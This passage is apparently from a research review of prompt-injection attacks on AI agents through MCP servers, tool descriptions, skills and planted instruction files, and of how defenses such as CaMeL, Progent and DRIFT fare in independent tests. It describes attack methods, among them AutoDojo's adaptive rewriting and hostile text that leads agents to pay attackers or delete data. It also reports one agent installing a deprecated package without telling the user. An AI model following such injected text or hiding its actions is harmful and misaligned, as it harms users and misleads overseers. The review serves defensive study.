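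Flaws like this let an outsider attack the server directly, so the study doesn't measure how often attacks cross between applications. But a direct attack can lead to one that crosses applications, because anyone who takes over a server controls the text it returns to agents.

The servers also change quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online without a security review, but short-lived test servers would produce the same pattern. Either way, a registry that checks an address once will soon have an outdated record.

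Padilla mostly blames MCP's history for the lack of logins. The protocol was designed mainly for servers on the user's computer, where the operating system keeps other people out. Web connections came later, and the standard developer tools didn't require a login. Padilla wants those tools to require OAuth unless a developer turns it off, and wants registries to show how each server handles logins.

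A major revision of MCP came out on July 28, four days after the last scan. According to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), the revision builds authorization around OAuth but moves responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to developers and the computers that agents run on. Padilla's figures predate this change and exclude servers on users' own computers, which may be the majority.

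### What malicious tools contain

The security vendor Ox Security analyzed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The components included JavaScript and Python packages, MCP servers, and agent skills, which are packaged instructions for doing a particular task.

Of the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22 percent contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16 percent ran code when installed or loaded. Of the flagged skills, 26 percent contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, 44 percent contained instructions to send data out, and none ran code when installed or loaded. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss components whose only hostile content is text.

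The 22 and 16 percent are shares of flagged servers, not of all MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say how many servers Ox flagged, so an organization can't use these figures to estimate how likely it is to choose a malicious server by accident.

Ox also reported that 82 percent of servers were malicious in the first version it observed. The magazine doesn't specify which servers were counted, but the figure can only refer to those Ox considered malicious. If the figure is right, cases like postmark-mcp are the exception, and the first review matters more than it would seem from those cases. SHIELD, the detector that learns normal behavior from a server's early results, would have no clean results to learn from on those servers. However, some of them may have had clean versions before Ox began looking in July.

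Even a careful first review can be difficult. Ox could identify who owned the source code for only 70 percent of MCP servers, compared with 93 percent of JavaScript packages. It also found that 67 percent of the servers ran on infrastructure the publisher controlled, where nobody else can verify which code is running.

### Why one review isn't enough

A review applies to the code and descriptions that existed at the time. *MCP-38* (2026), a March catalog of threats, points out that MCP gave applications no way to verify that a tool's description or code hadn't changed since the user authorized it. *ETDI* (2025) notes that applications also couldn't verify who made a tool, so a malicious tool could copy another tool's description and claim to come from the same company.

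*ETDI* proposes adding OAuth to tool definitions to make it harder to impersonate a tool or change its definition later. Neither this nor comparing a tool's description with a saved, approved copy proves that the code on a remote server is harmless, or that it is still the code someone reviewed.

Running a server locally gives an organization more control, but less than it might expect. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a test in which Corelight, a security vendor, set an MCP server to run one exact release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including one that handled encryption. The release hadn't changed, but the program that started the server ignored the project's list of exact package versions and downloaded newer ones.

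MCP servers on that computer connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so a malicious package could have had access to all of them. Corelight then checked the recommended installation methods for 35 MCP servers and found that 23 could pick up new packages in much the same way.

To keep packages from changing between starts, Corelight installed five servers once from exact package lists and then started those copies directly. No package changed over two weeks and 457 starts. But when Corelight froze one of the servers, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the usual launcher would have fetched, and some were important for security. An organization that freezes its tools therefore has to keep reviewing updates.

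Reviewing tools one at a time can also miss attacks. ShareLock, an attack published in 2026, splits its instructions across several tool descriptions. A reviewer who reads each description alone may find nothing hostile, but the agent's model receives them all together. The malicious companion tools that Li and colleagues studied, such as the ticker converter, can also look harmless alone.

A registry can't review every combination of its tools, since 1,000 tools make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. An agent with ten tools has only 45 pairs, and a reviewer can check all its tool descriptions as a single text. The application maker or the deploying organization is therefore much better placed to look for attacks that involve several tools, but would have to check again whenever someone adds a tool or a description changes.

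### What a tool's developer can fix

A tool's developer doesn't know what the user asked for but can restrict what the tool accepts. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) built MCP servers for handling email, processing documents, and monitoring cryptocurrency. They deliberately included common mistakes in the servers, such as accepting any text as a destination, not checking sensitive arguments, and keeping incomplete logs.

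Hao and Tan then made a hardened version of each server. They added lists of permitted destinations, checks on sensitive arguments and better logs, and removed data-routing rules from the tool descriptions. The changes averaged 27 lines of code per server. A code scanner found 29 problems in the original servers and none in the hardened ones. This isn't very surprising, since the scanner looks for the same mistakes the changes were meant to correct.

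Attacks on the two versions gave mixed results:

| Work | Attacks succeeded, original (%) | Attacks succeeded, hardened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Email | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| Documents | 8.3 | 25.0 |

The paper lists 36 runs for each kind of work. If each version had 36 runs, successful attacks for documents rose from 3 to 9, which could be chance. The drop for email is much harder to explain by chance. For cryptocurrency, half of the attacks still worked on a server with no remaining scanner findings.

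Hao and Tan also give each server a risk score:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage).

Exposure is a weighted count of the sensitive things a server can do, and control coverage is the share of that exposure with controls such as argument checks or logs. The email server's exposure was 14, and its coverage rose from 0.25 to 0.70, so its score fell from 10.5 to 4.2. The document server's score fell from 15.75 to 5.40, even though more attacks succeeded against it. The score uses weights chosen by hand and reflects whether controls exist, not how well they work, so it could easily mislead an organization that used it to choose tools.

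The best result came from a small test in which an attacker's address for a message appeared only in an image. The agent sent the message to the attacker in all five runs with the original server but never with the hardened server, whose type of check doesn't have to recognize a hostile image. The agent still used the messaging tool in every run with the hardened server.

A permitted destination can still receive the wrong data, such as salaries pasted into an email to John. Hao and Tan treat forwarding between tools as a fault that only a record of the actual calls can confirm. The application maker or the deploying organization has to keep that record, since each tool's developer can see only one end of the transfer.

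For the faults that don't depend on such a record, they propose a bill of materials for each MCP server. It would list the server's tools, descriptions, parameters and controls, so an organization could compare the lists after an update. An automatic checker based on these lists found all 12 of the faults in the test, but it also flagged 9 of the 12 cases without a fault, and someone would have to sort through those warnings. The attack tests used only older OpenAI models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, so the rates may be quite different for current agents.

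### Gaps between the parties

An attack can succeed even when every party's controls work as designed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports on a plain text file that the security company Forever found on a customer's computer. Developers use this kind of file to give instructions to coding agents. A website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without asking. The operating system asks for approval before it runs a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

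Codex follows these files in folders it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, which mostly used a harmless substitute for the malicious package, the attack worked on Codex in more than 90 percent of attempts. The attack also changed settings that apply to every later Codex session on that computer.

The browser's developer could require approval before a site saves an instruction file, and the operating system's developer could extend its approval check to these files. The simplest fix would probably be for the agent application to ignore instruction files in Downloads, because only that application treats them as more than text.

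Responsibility is even less clear when nobody maintains a tool. Glow Labs, part of a security vendor, describes coding sessions in which agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, 2026). In 98 percent of these sessions, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from its training data. Glow looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents choose one.

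One of the abandoned servers lets an agent control a web browser. A flaw in it lets a prompt injection start any program on the computer, even though the user approved only web browsing. The maintainers told Glow that they wouldn't fix the flaw, because they had archived the project in May 2025. Glow hadn't found any attacks that used it.

Glow's researcher Nadav Claude Cohen sees four groups that could help, but each has a limitation:

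- **Makers of agent applications** could block abandoned servers or warn users about them. This protects only the users of applications that do it.
- **Model developers** could update what their models know about these servers, but retraining is expensive and Cohen thinks it is unlikely.
- **Package owners** could fix the flaws. Cohen calls this the only fix that protects people who keep using the servers, but the owners have declined.
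- **Security companies** can check an agent's actions before they run, using connections that many agent applications already provide. This works now, but only for people who install the extra software, and Glow has a commercial interest in recommending it.

Telling the agent to check first isn't reliable either. In one session, the agent looked up a package, got a notice that the owner had deprecated it, and installed it anyway without telling the user. An organization could instead keep its own list of approved servers and prevent its agents from installing anything else.

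## How the defenses fare in independent tests

Before relying on any of these defenses, an organization would want test results from people who didn't design them. Most of the attack success rates so far come from the defenses' own developers, and many are based on AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. Independent tests are fewer and usually less favorable, especially when the attacker can adapt.

### What AgentDojo measures

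AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) gives an agent simulated tools for banking, Slack, travel and office work, and the agent's tool calls change the state of the simulation. Within each of these four areas, the test pairs every user task with every attacker goal. Banking, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases. In each case, the agent works on the user's task and encounters hostile text in something it reads, such as a bill or a hotel review. Software then checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

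Some of these attacks enter through one tool and take effect in another. For example, a malicious bill in the user's files can trigger a bank transfer. But all the tools belong to one simulation, and the usual scores don't separate attacks that cross between applications from those that don't.

The attack text is also fixed. The standard version is written as a message from the user, so a filter can score well just by recognizing that style. A low attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defense. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard text worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 percent of cases without any defense, so even a useless defense would have scored very well on that model.

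Xiang and colleagues warn that such tests can make defenses look safer and more useful than they are. Few of the tasks require a change of plan or policy, so a defense that can't make such changes loses few points.

### How AutoDojo adapts an attack

AutoDojo keeps AgentDojo's tasks but rewrites the hostile text after each attempt. Its attacker can post content that the agent will read and can count successes, for example by checking how many payments arrive. The attacker doesn't know what the user asked for, which defense the agent uses, or why an attempt failed. For each attacker goal, AutoDojo does the following:

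1. It tries several existing attack texts and ranks them by number of successes.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the top five, guesses what kind of defense is active, and recommends a change.
3. The model writes one new text, usually by revising or combining earlier ones.
4. AutoDojo runs the agent on the user tasks that read the same content and adds the new text to the ranking.

The score of a text *x* is

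*S*(*x*) = Σ *s*(*c*, *x*),

where *s*(*c*, *x*) is 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case *c* and 0 if it doesn't. AutoDojo repeats steps 2 to 4 six times and keeps the best new text.

In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences, stripped out the standard attack, and the agent did nothing harmful. AutoDojo's version of the attack looked like an ordinary part of the bill but named the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

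The test isn't fully independent, because some of its authors also worked on PIGuard, DRIFT, and ROPE. ROPE is a newer system-level defense that blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from untrusted content.

### What AutoDojo found

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on 389 cases from banking, Slack and travel. They left out office work because in about half of those cases the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

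| Defense | Type | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Fixed attack succeeded (%) | AutoDojo succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| Reminder | Prompt | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 59.6 | 51.7 | 46.8 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 63.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
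| Progent | System | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| DRIFT | System | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| CaMeL | System | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROPE | System | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, mostly against weak defenses, where a blunt command works well. The researchers required it to produce new text, but a real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two figures is more realistic.

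The figures for Progent and DRIFT may still be too low. Both use a second model while the agent works. To save money, the researchers developed the attacks against a cheaper second model than the one in the final test, so the attacks weren't tuned exactly to the model they faced in that test.

The system-level defenses also did fairly well with the other four models:

| Model | AutoDojo succeeded, no defense (%) | Progent (%) | DRIFT (%) | CaMeL (%) | Tasks completed, no defense (%) | Progent (%) | DRIFT (%) | CaMeL (%) |
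|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 63.2 | 57.9 | 66.7 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 89.5 | 78.9 | 59.6 | 38.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 70.2 | 63.2 | 45.6 | 40.4 |

Small differences here mean little, because one percentage point is about four attacks and a single task changes utility by nearly two points. The larger differences in utility are more reliable. With three of the five models, CaMeL completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Ma and colleagues report that Progent lowers utility by up to 7 points, which is correct for the three models in their main comparison, but with DeepSeek-v4-Flash the drop was almost 11 points.

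Across the five models, about 12 of 1,945 AutoDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, all of them in travel tasks. Some of these may be cases where the agent quoted a hotel review and AgentDojo counted the quote as a successful attack.

### Why some defenses held up better

Filters and prompts depend on hostile text looking like an instruction, but AutoDojo can make it look like ordinary data. DRIFT's injection isolator has the same weakness. AutoDojo more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT with every model, though the rate stayed below 10 percent.

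Rewording the hostile text doesn't change which calls a given Progent policy allows, though it could influence the model that updates the policy. It also doesn't change where a call's arguments came from, which is what CaMeL and ROPE check. These explanations fit the results, but Ma and colleagues didn't test them by removing one feature at a time.

Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user's request left more to outside content. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups. In the first, the user specifies the action and all its details. In the second, the user names the action but some details come from outside content, as with the bill. In the third, the action itself also comes from outside content, for example when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list. Against GPT-4o-mini protected by PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3, 31.1 and 54.2 percent of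 cases in the three groups, respectively.

Progent and DRIFT mostly avoided this pattern, partly because they often gave the agent read-only access during tasks in the third group. That blocks the attack, but it also prevents the agent from carrying out the items on the user's own list. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 5 of 24 attacks in this group still succeeded against Progent.

AgentDojo has only four such tasks among the 57 in this test, while AgentDyn, a suite of more open-ended tasks, has 12 out of 60. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent completed 6.7 percent of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 46.7 percent without a defense, and 12.7 percent of AutoDojo's attacks still succeeded. DRIFT completed 18.3 percent of tasks and allowed 7.7 percent of attacks. ROPE completed 43.3 percent and allowed 2.9 percent, but it has the same lead author as AutoDojo, so someone else should repeat that test. AutoDojo did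 not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required many new policies. AgentDyn had reported that CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

These results make Progent's small utility cost on AgentDojo look like a product of AgentDojo's simple tasks.

### Attackers who know the defense

*The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues first published in October 2025, gave attackers far more help. Ma and colleagues describe attackers who knew exactly how each defense worked and had plenty of computing power. Some used the model's internal workings to search for text that would get past the defense. Others trained a model to attack, or had a model revise its own attempts with advice from human experts. The attackers broke most of the tested defenses, with success rates above 90 percent.

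The study tested only defenses that relied on prompts, training or filters, so its 90 percent figure can't be applied to system-level defenses such as CaMeL, Progent or DRIFT. AutoDojo did test them, but with an attacker who had six attempts and almost no information. A better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 percent when the researchers gave it PIGuard's internal scores and the reason each attempt failed. Its rewritten text got past the filter more easily but was less persuasive to the agent. A human expert would probably have made better use of the same information.

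### Attacks between working web applications

Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, tested attacks between separate web applications. They ran browser agents on a closed network with four applications: Gitea for software projects, a forum called Postmill, a marketplace called Classifieds, and Northwind, a database of customers and orders. MUZZLE finds attacks in three phases:

1. It runs the agent on an ordinary task and records what the agent reads. It then ranks the parts of those pages where an attacker could put text.
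2. It puts a placeholder in the most promising place to find out what the agent's model will read around it, and writes hostile text to fit.
3. It runs the task again with the hostile text in place. If the attack fails, MUZZLE works out whether to change the text or try another place.

This attacker can read everything that a copy of the agent sends to its model while preparing an attack. The attacker usually needs only an ordinary user account to carry it out, for example by commenting on a software issue.

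MUZZLE found 44 successful attacks across three models and two agent designs. Three crossed from one application to another, in two scenarios that the researchers ran five times each with GPT-4o:

| Where the agent read the hostile text | Effect in the other application | Agent adopted the attacker's goal | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Classifieds listing | Deleted a table in Northwind | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
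| A Gitea issue | Deleted the user's Postmill account | 4 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The three "attacks" therefore appear to be successful runs, not three separate methods. In six other runs, the agent started to follow the attacker's instructions but didn't finish. Syros and colleagues attribute such failures to the model's safety training, its limited ability, or obstacles in the application. A more capable agent might have got further.

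The browser's protections didn't stop these attacks, because the agent opened the second application just as a user would. The main tests used agents without any added defense. A rule that kept the agent on Classifieds would have blocked the first attack, since the user's task didn't involve Northwind. A user who needed both applications for one task would be harder to protect.

### Agents that use a command line

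*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that do everything by typing shell commands. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and organizing files, and 56 handwritten attacks that don't adapt to the defense. Hostile text can enter through file names, file contents, settings files, command output or archives. *INFUSE* records the entry point of each attack but reports the defense results by model, so it isn't clear whether any defense works better at one entry point than another.

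Across 19 undefended models, 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded on average. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 26.3 percent of the time, but it still completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of attacked runs. It often treated a planted instruction as part of the task, so a user who checked only the finished work might not notice anything wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues compared defenses on tasks where attacks were especially successful, with an average success rate of 58.2 percent. Telling the agent to ignore outside instructions and repeating this after every command reduced the rate to 14.3 percent. Two safety classifiers reduced it only to about 44 percent. The reminder in AutoDojo's test was far less effective, even against the fixed attack, so the 14.3 percent rate may not hold for other agents or attacks.

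They also built shell versions of Progent and CaMeL and compared them with undefended agents on the same cases:

| Model | Attacks succeeded, no defense (%) | Progent version (%) | CaMeL version (%) | Tasks completed, no defense (%) | Progent version (%) | CaMeL version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 35.0 | 31.5 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7 | 30.5 | 31.9 | 23.6 | 6.0 | 25.0 |
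| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 17.0 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 63.5 | 55.2 | 71.5 | 25.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 27.1 | 9.2 | – | – | – |

Neither the shell version of Progent nor that of CaMeL measurably reduced attacks, but both are poor substitutes for the original systems. Progent normally checks calls with named arguments, while the shell version had to split free-form commands into parts and compare them with a list. The CaMeL version checked where commands could send or write data, but it had no interpreter or quarantined model, so the main model read the hostile text directly. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to these shell versions.

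The scoring may also have understated the benefit. A language model judged each run and could count an agent as compromised for adopting the attacker's goal, even if the attack never took effect. A monitor that blocked the resulting command might therefore get no credit.

The results are still a useful warning about rules for shell commands. The Progent version cut utility by about two-thirds or more with three of the four models measured, without a clear security benefit. Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model itself to resist injections, did better, reducing the attack success rate from 25.8 to 11.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 29.6 to 7.8 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one.

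The software around the model also affects whether attacks succeed. When the researchers repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code or Codex, only 102 worked again. Some of that drop could be chance, because they repeated only attacks that had already worked once.

### When the scoring assumes the result

In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) report a more basic scoring error in their own earlier study. They had given agents either normal or hostile tool descriptions and recorded successful attacks only with the hostile ones, but their scoring rule guaranteed that result.

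Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the weather and send it to a colleague, and the agent does exactly that. The rule scored these two calls as harmless with normal descriptions but could score them as a successful attack with hostile ones, because it checked only for a hostile description and the use of at least two tools.

Ahmed and Abbas rescored the runs without using the type of description. In 58 of 70 cases previously labeled as attacks or attempted attacks, the agent had correctly done what the user authorized. Three leaks of protected data and one message to an unauthorized recipient were real.

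They propose a simple test for such errors. Let *B* be a record of what the agent did, and *T*₀ and *T*₁ be two test conditions, such as normal and hostile descriptions. A scoring rule *f* should satisfy

*f*(*B*, *T*₀) = *f*(*B*, *T*₁).

If the score changes with the condition while the agent's behavior stays the same, the score partly measures the condition. A scoring rule can pass this test and still be wrong, for example if it misstates what the user authorized.

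The audit found other problems that could affect any test of a defense. The study's 10,200 recorded runs were repeats of 180 distinct requests based on 15 situations. The records listed different defenses, but the agents received identical prompts under all of them, so no defense was tested. And 84 of the 180 requests produced output that the software couldn't use, including all 45 from one model. Counting these as resisted attacks would have made that model look perfectly secure.

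In a sample that people also reviewed, the INFUSE judge missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the reviewers found that the agent had followed the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues also use automatic checks for evidence such as changed files, but these sometimes flag things the agent would have done without the attack.

### Results side by side

The table collects results from this section and earlier ones. Figures in parentheses are for the same agent without the defense, where the researchers tested it that way. Figures from different tests aren't directly comparable, because the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. No test in the table combines a system-level defense, an adaptive attacker, and separate working applications.

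| Defense | Test and model | Who ran it | Attacker | Attacks succeeded (%) | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Crosses between applications? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | Adaptive | 7.7 (52.4) | 63.2 (66.7) | Some cases, simulated |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | Adaptive | 6.4 (52.4) | 49.1 (66.7) | Some cases, simulated |
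| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | Adaptive | 0.0 (52.4) | 26.3 (66.7) | Some cases, simulated |
| Progent | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | Adaptive | 12.7 (59.1) | 6.7 (46.7) | Not reported separately |
| DRIFT | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | Ma and colleagues | Adaptive | 7.7 (59.1) | 18.3 (46.7) | Not reported separately |
| CaMeL, policies on | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | Garby and colleagues | Fixed | 0.0 of finished runs | 37.5 | Some cases, simulated |
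| IsolateGPT | AgentDojo | Ji and colleagues | Fixed | 0.8 (39.1) | Not measured | Some cases, simulated |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo | Its developers | Fixed | 0.0 (39.1) | Not measured | Some cases, simulated |
| ACE | InjecAgent, GPT-4o | Its developers | Fixed | 0.0 | 83.6, with attacks present | Yes, simulated |
| Progent, shell version | INFUSE, GPT-4o-mini | Nguyen and colleagues | Fixed | 43.0 (46.5) | 17.0 (54.0), with attacks present | No |
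| CaMeL, shell version | INFUSE, GPT-4o-mini | Nguyen and colleagues | Fixed | 43.0 (46.5) | 31.5 (54.0), with attacks present | No |
| None | MUZZLE, GPT-4o | Syros and colleagues | Adaptive | 3 of 10 runs | Not measured | Yes, working web applications |
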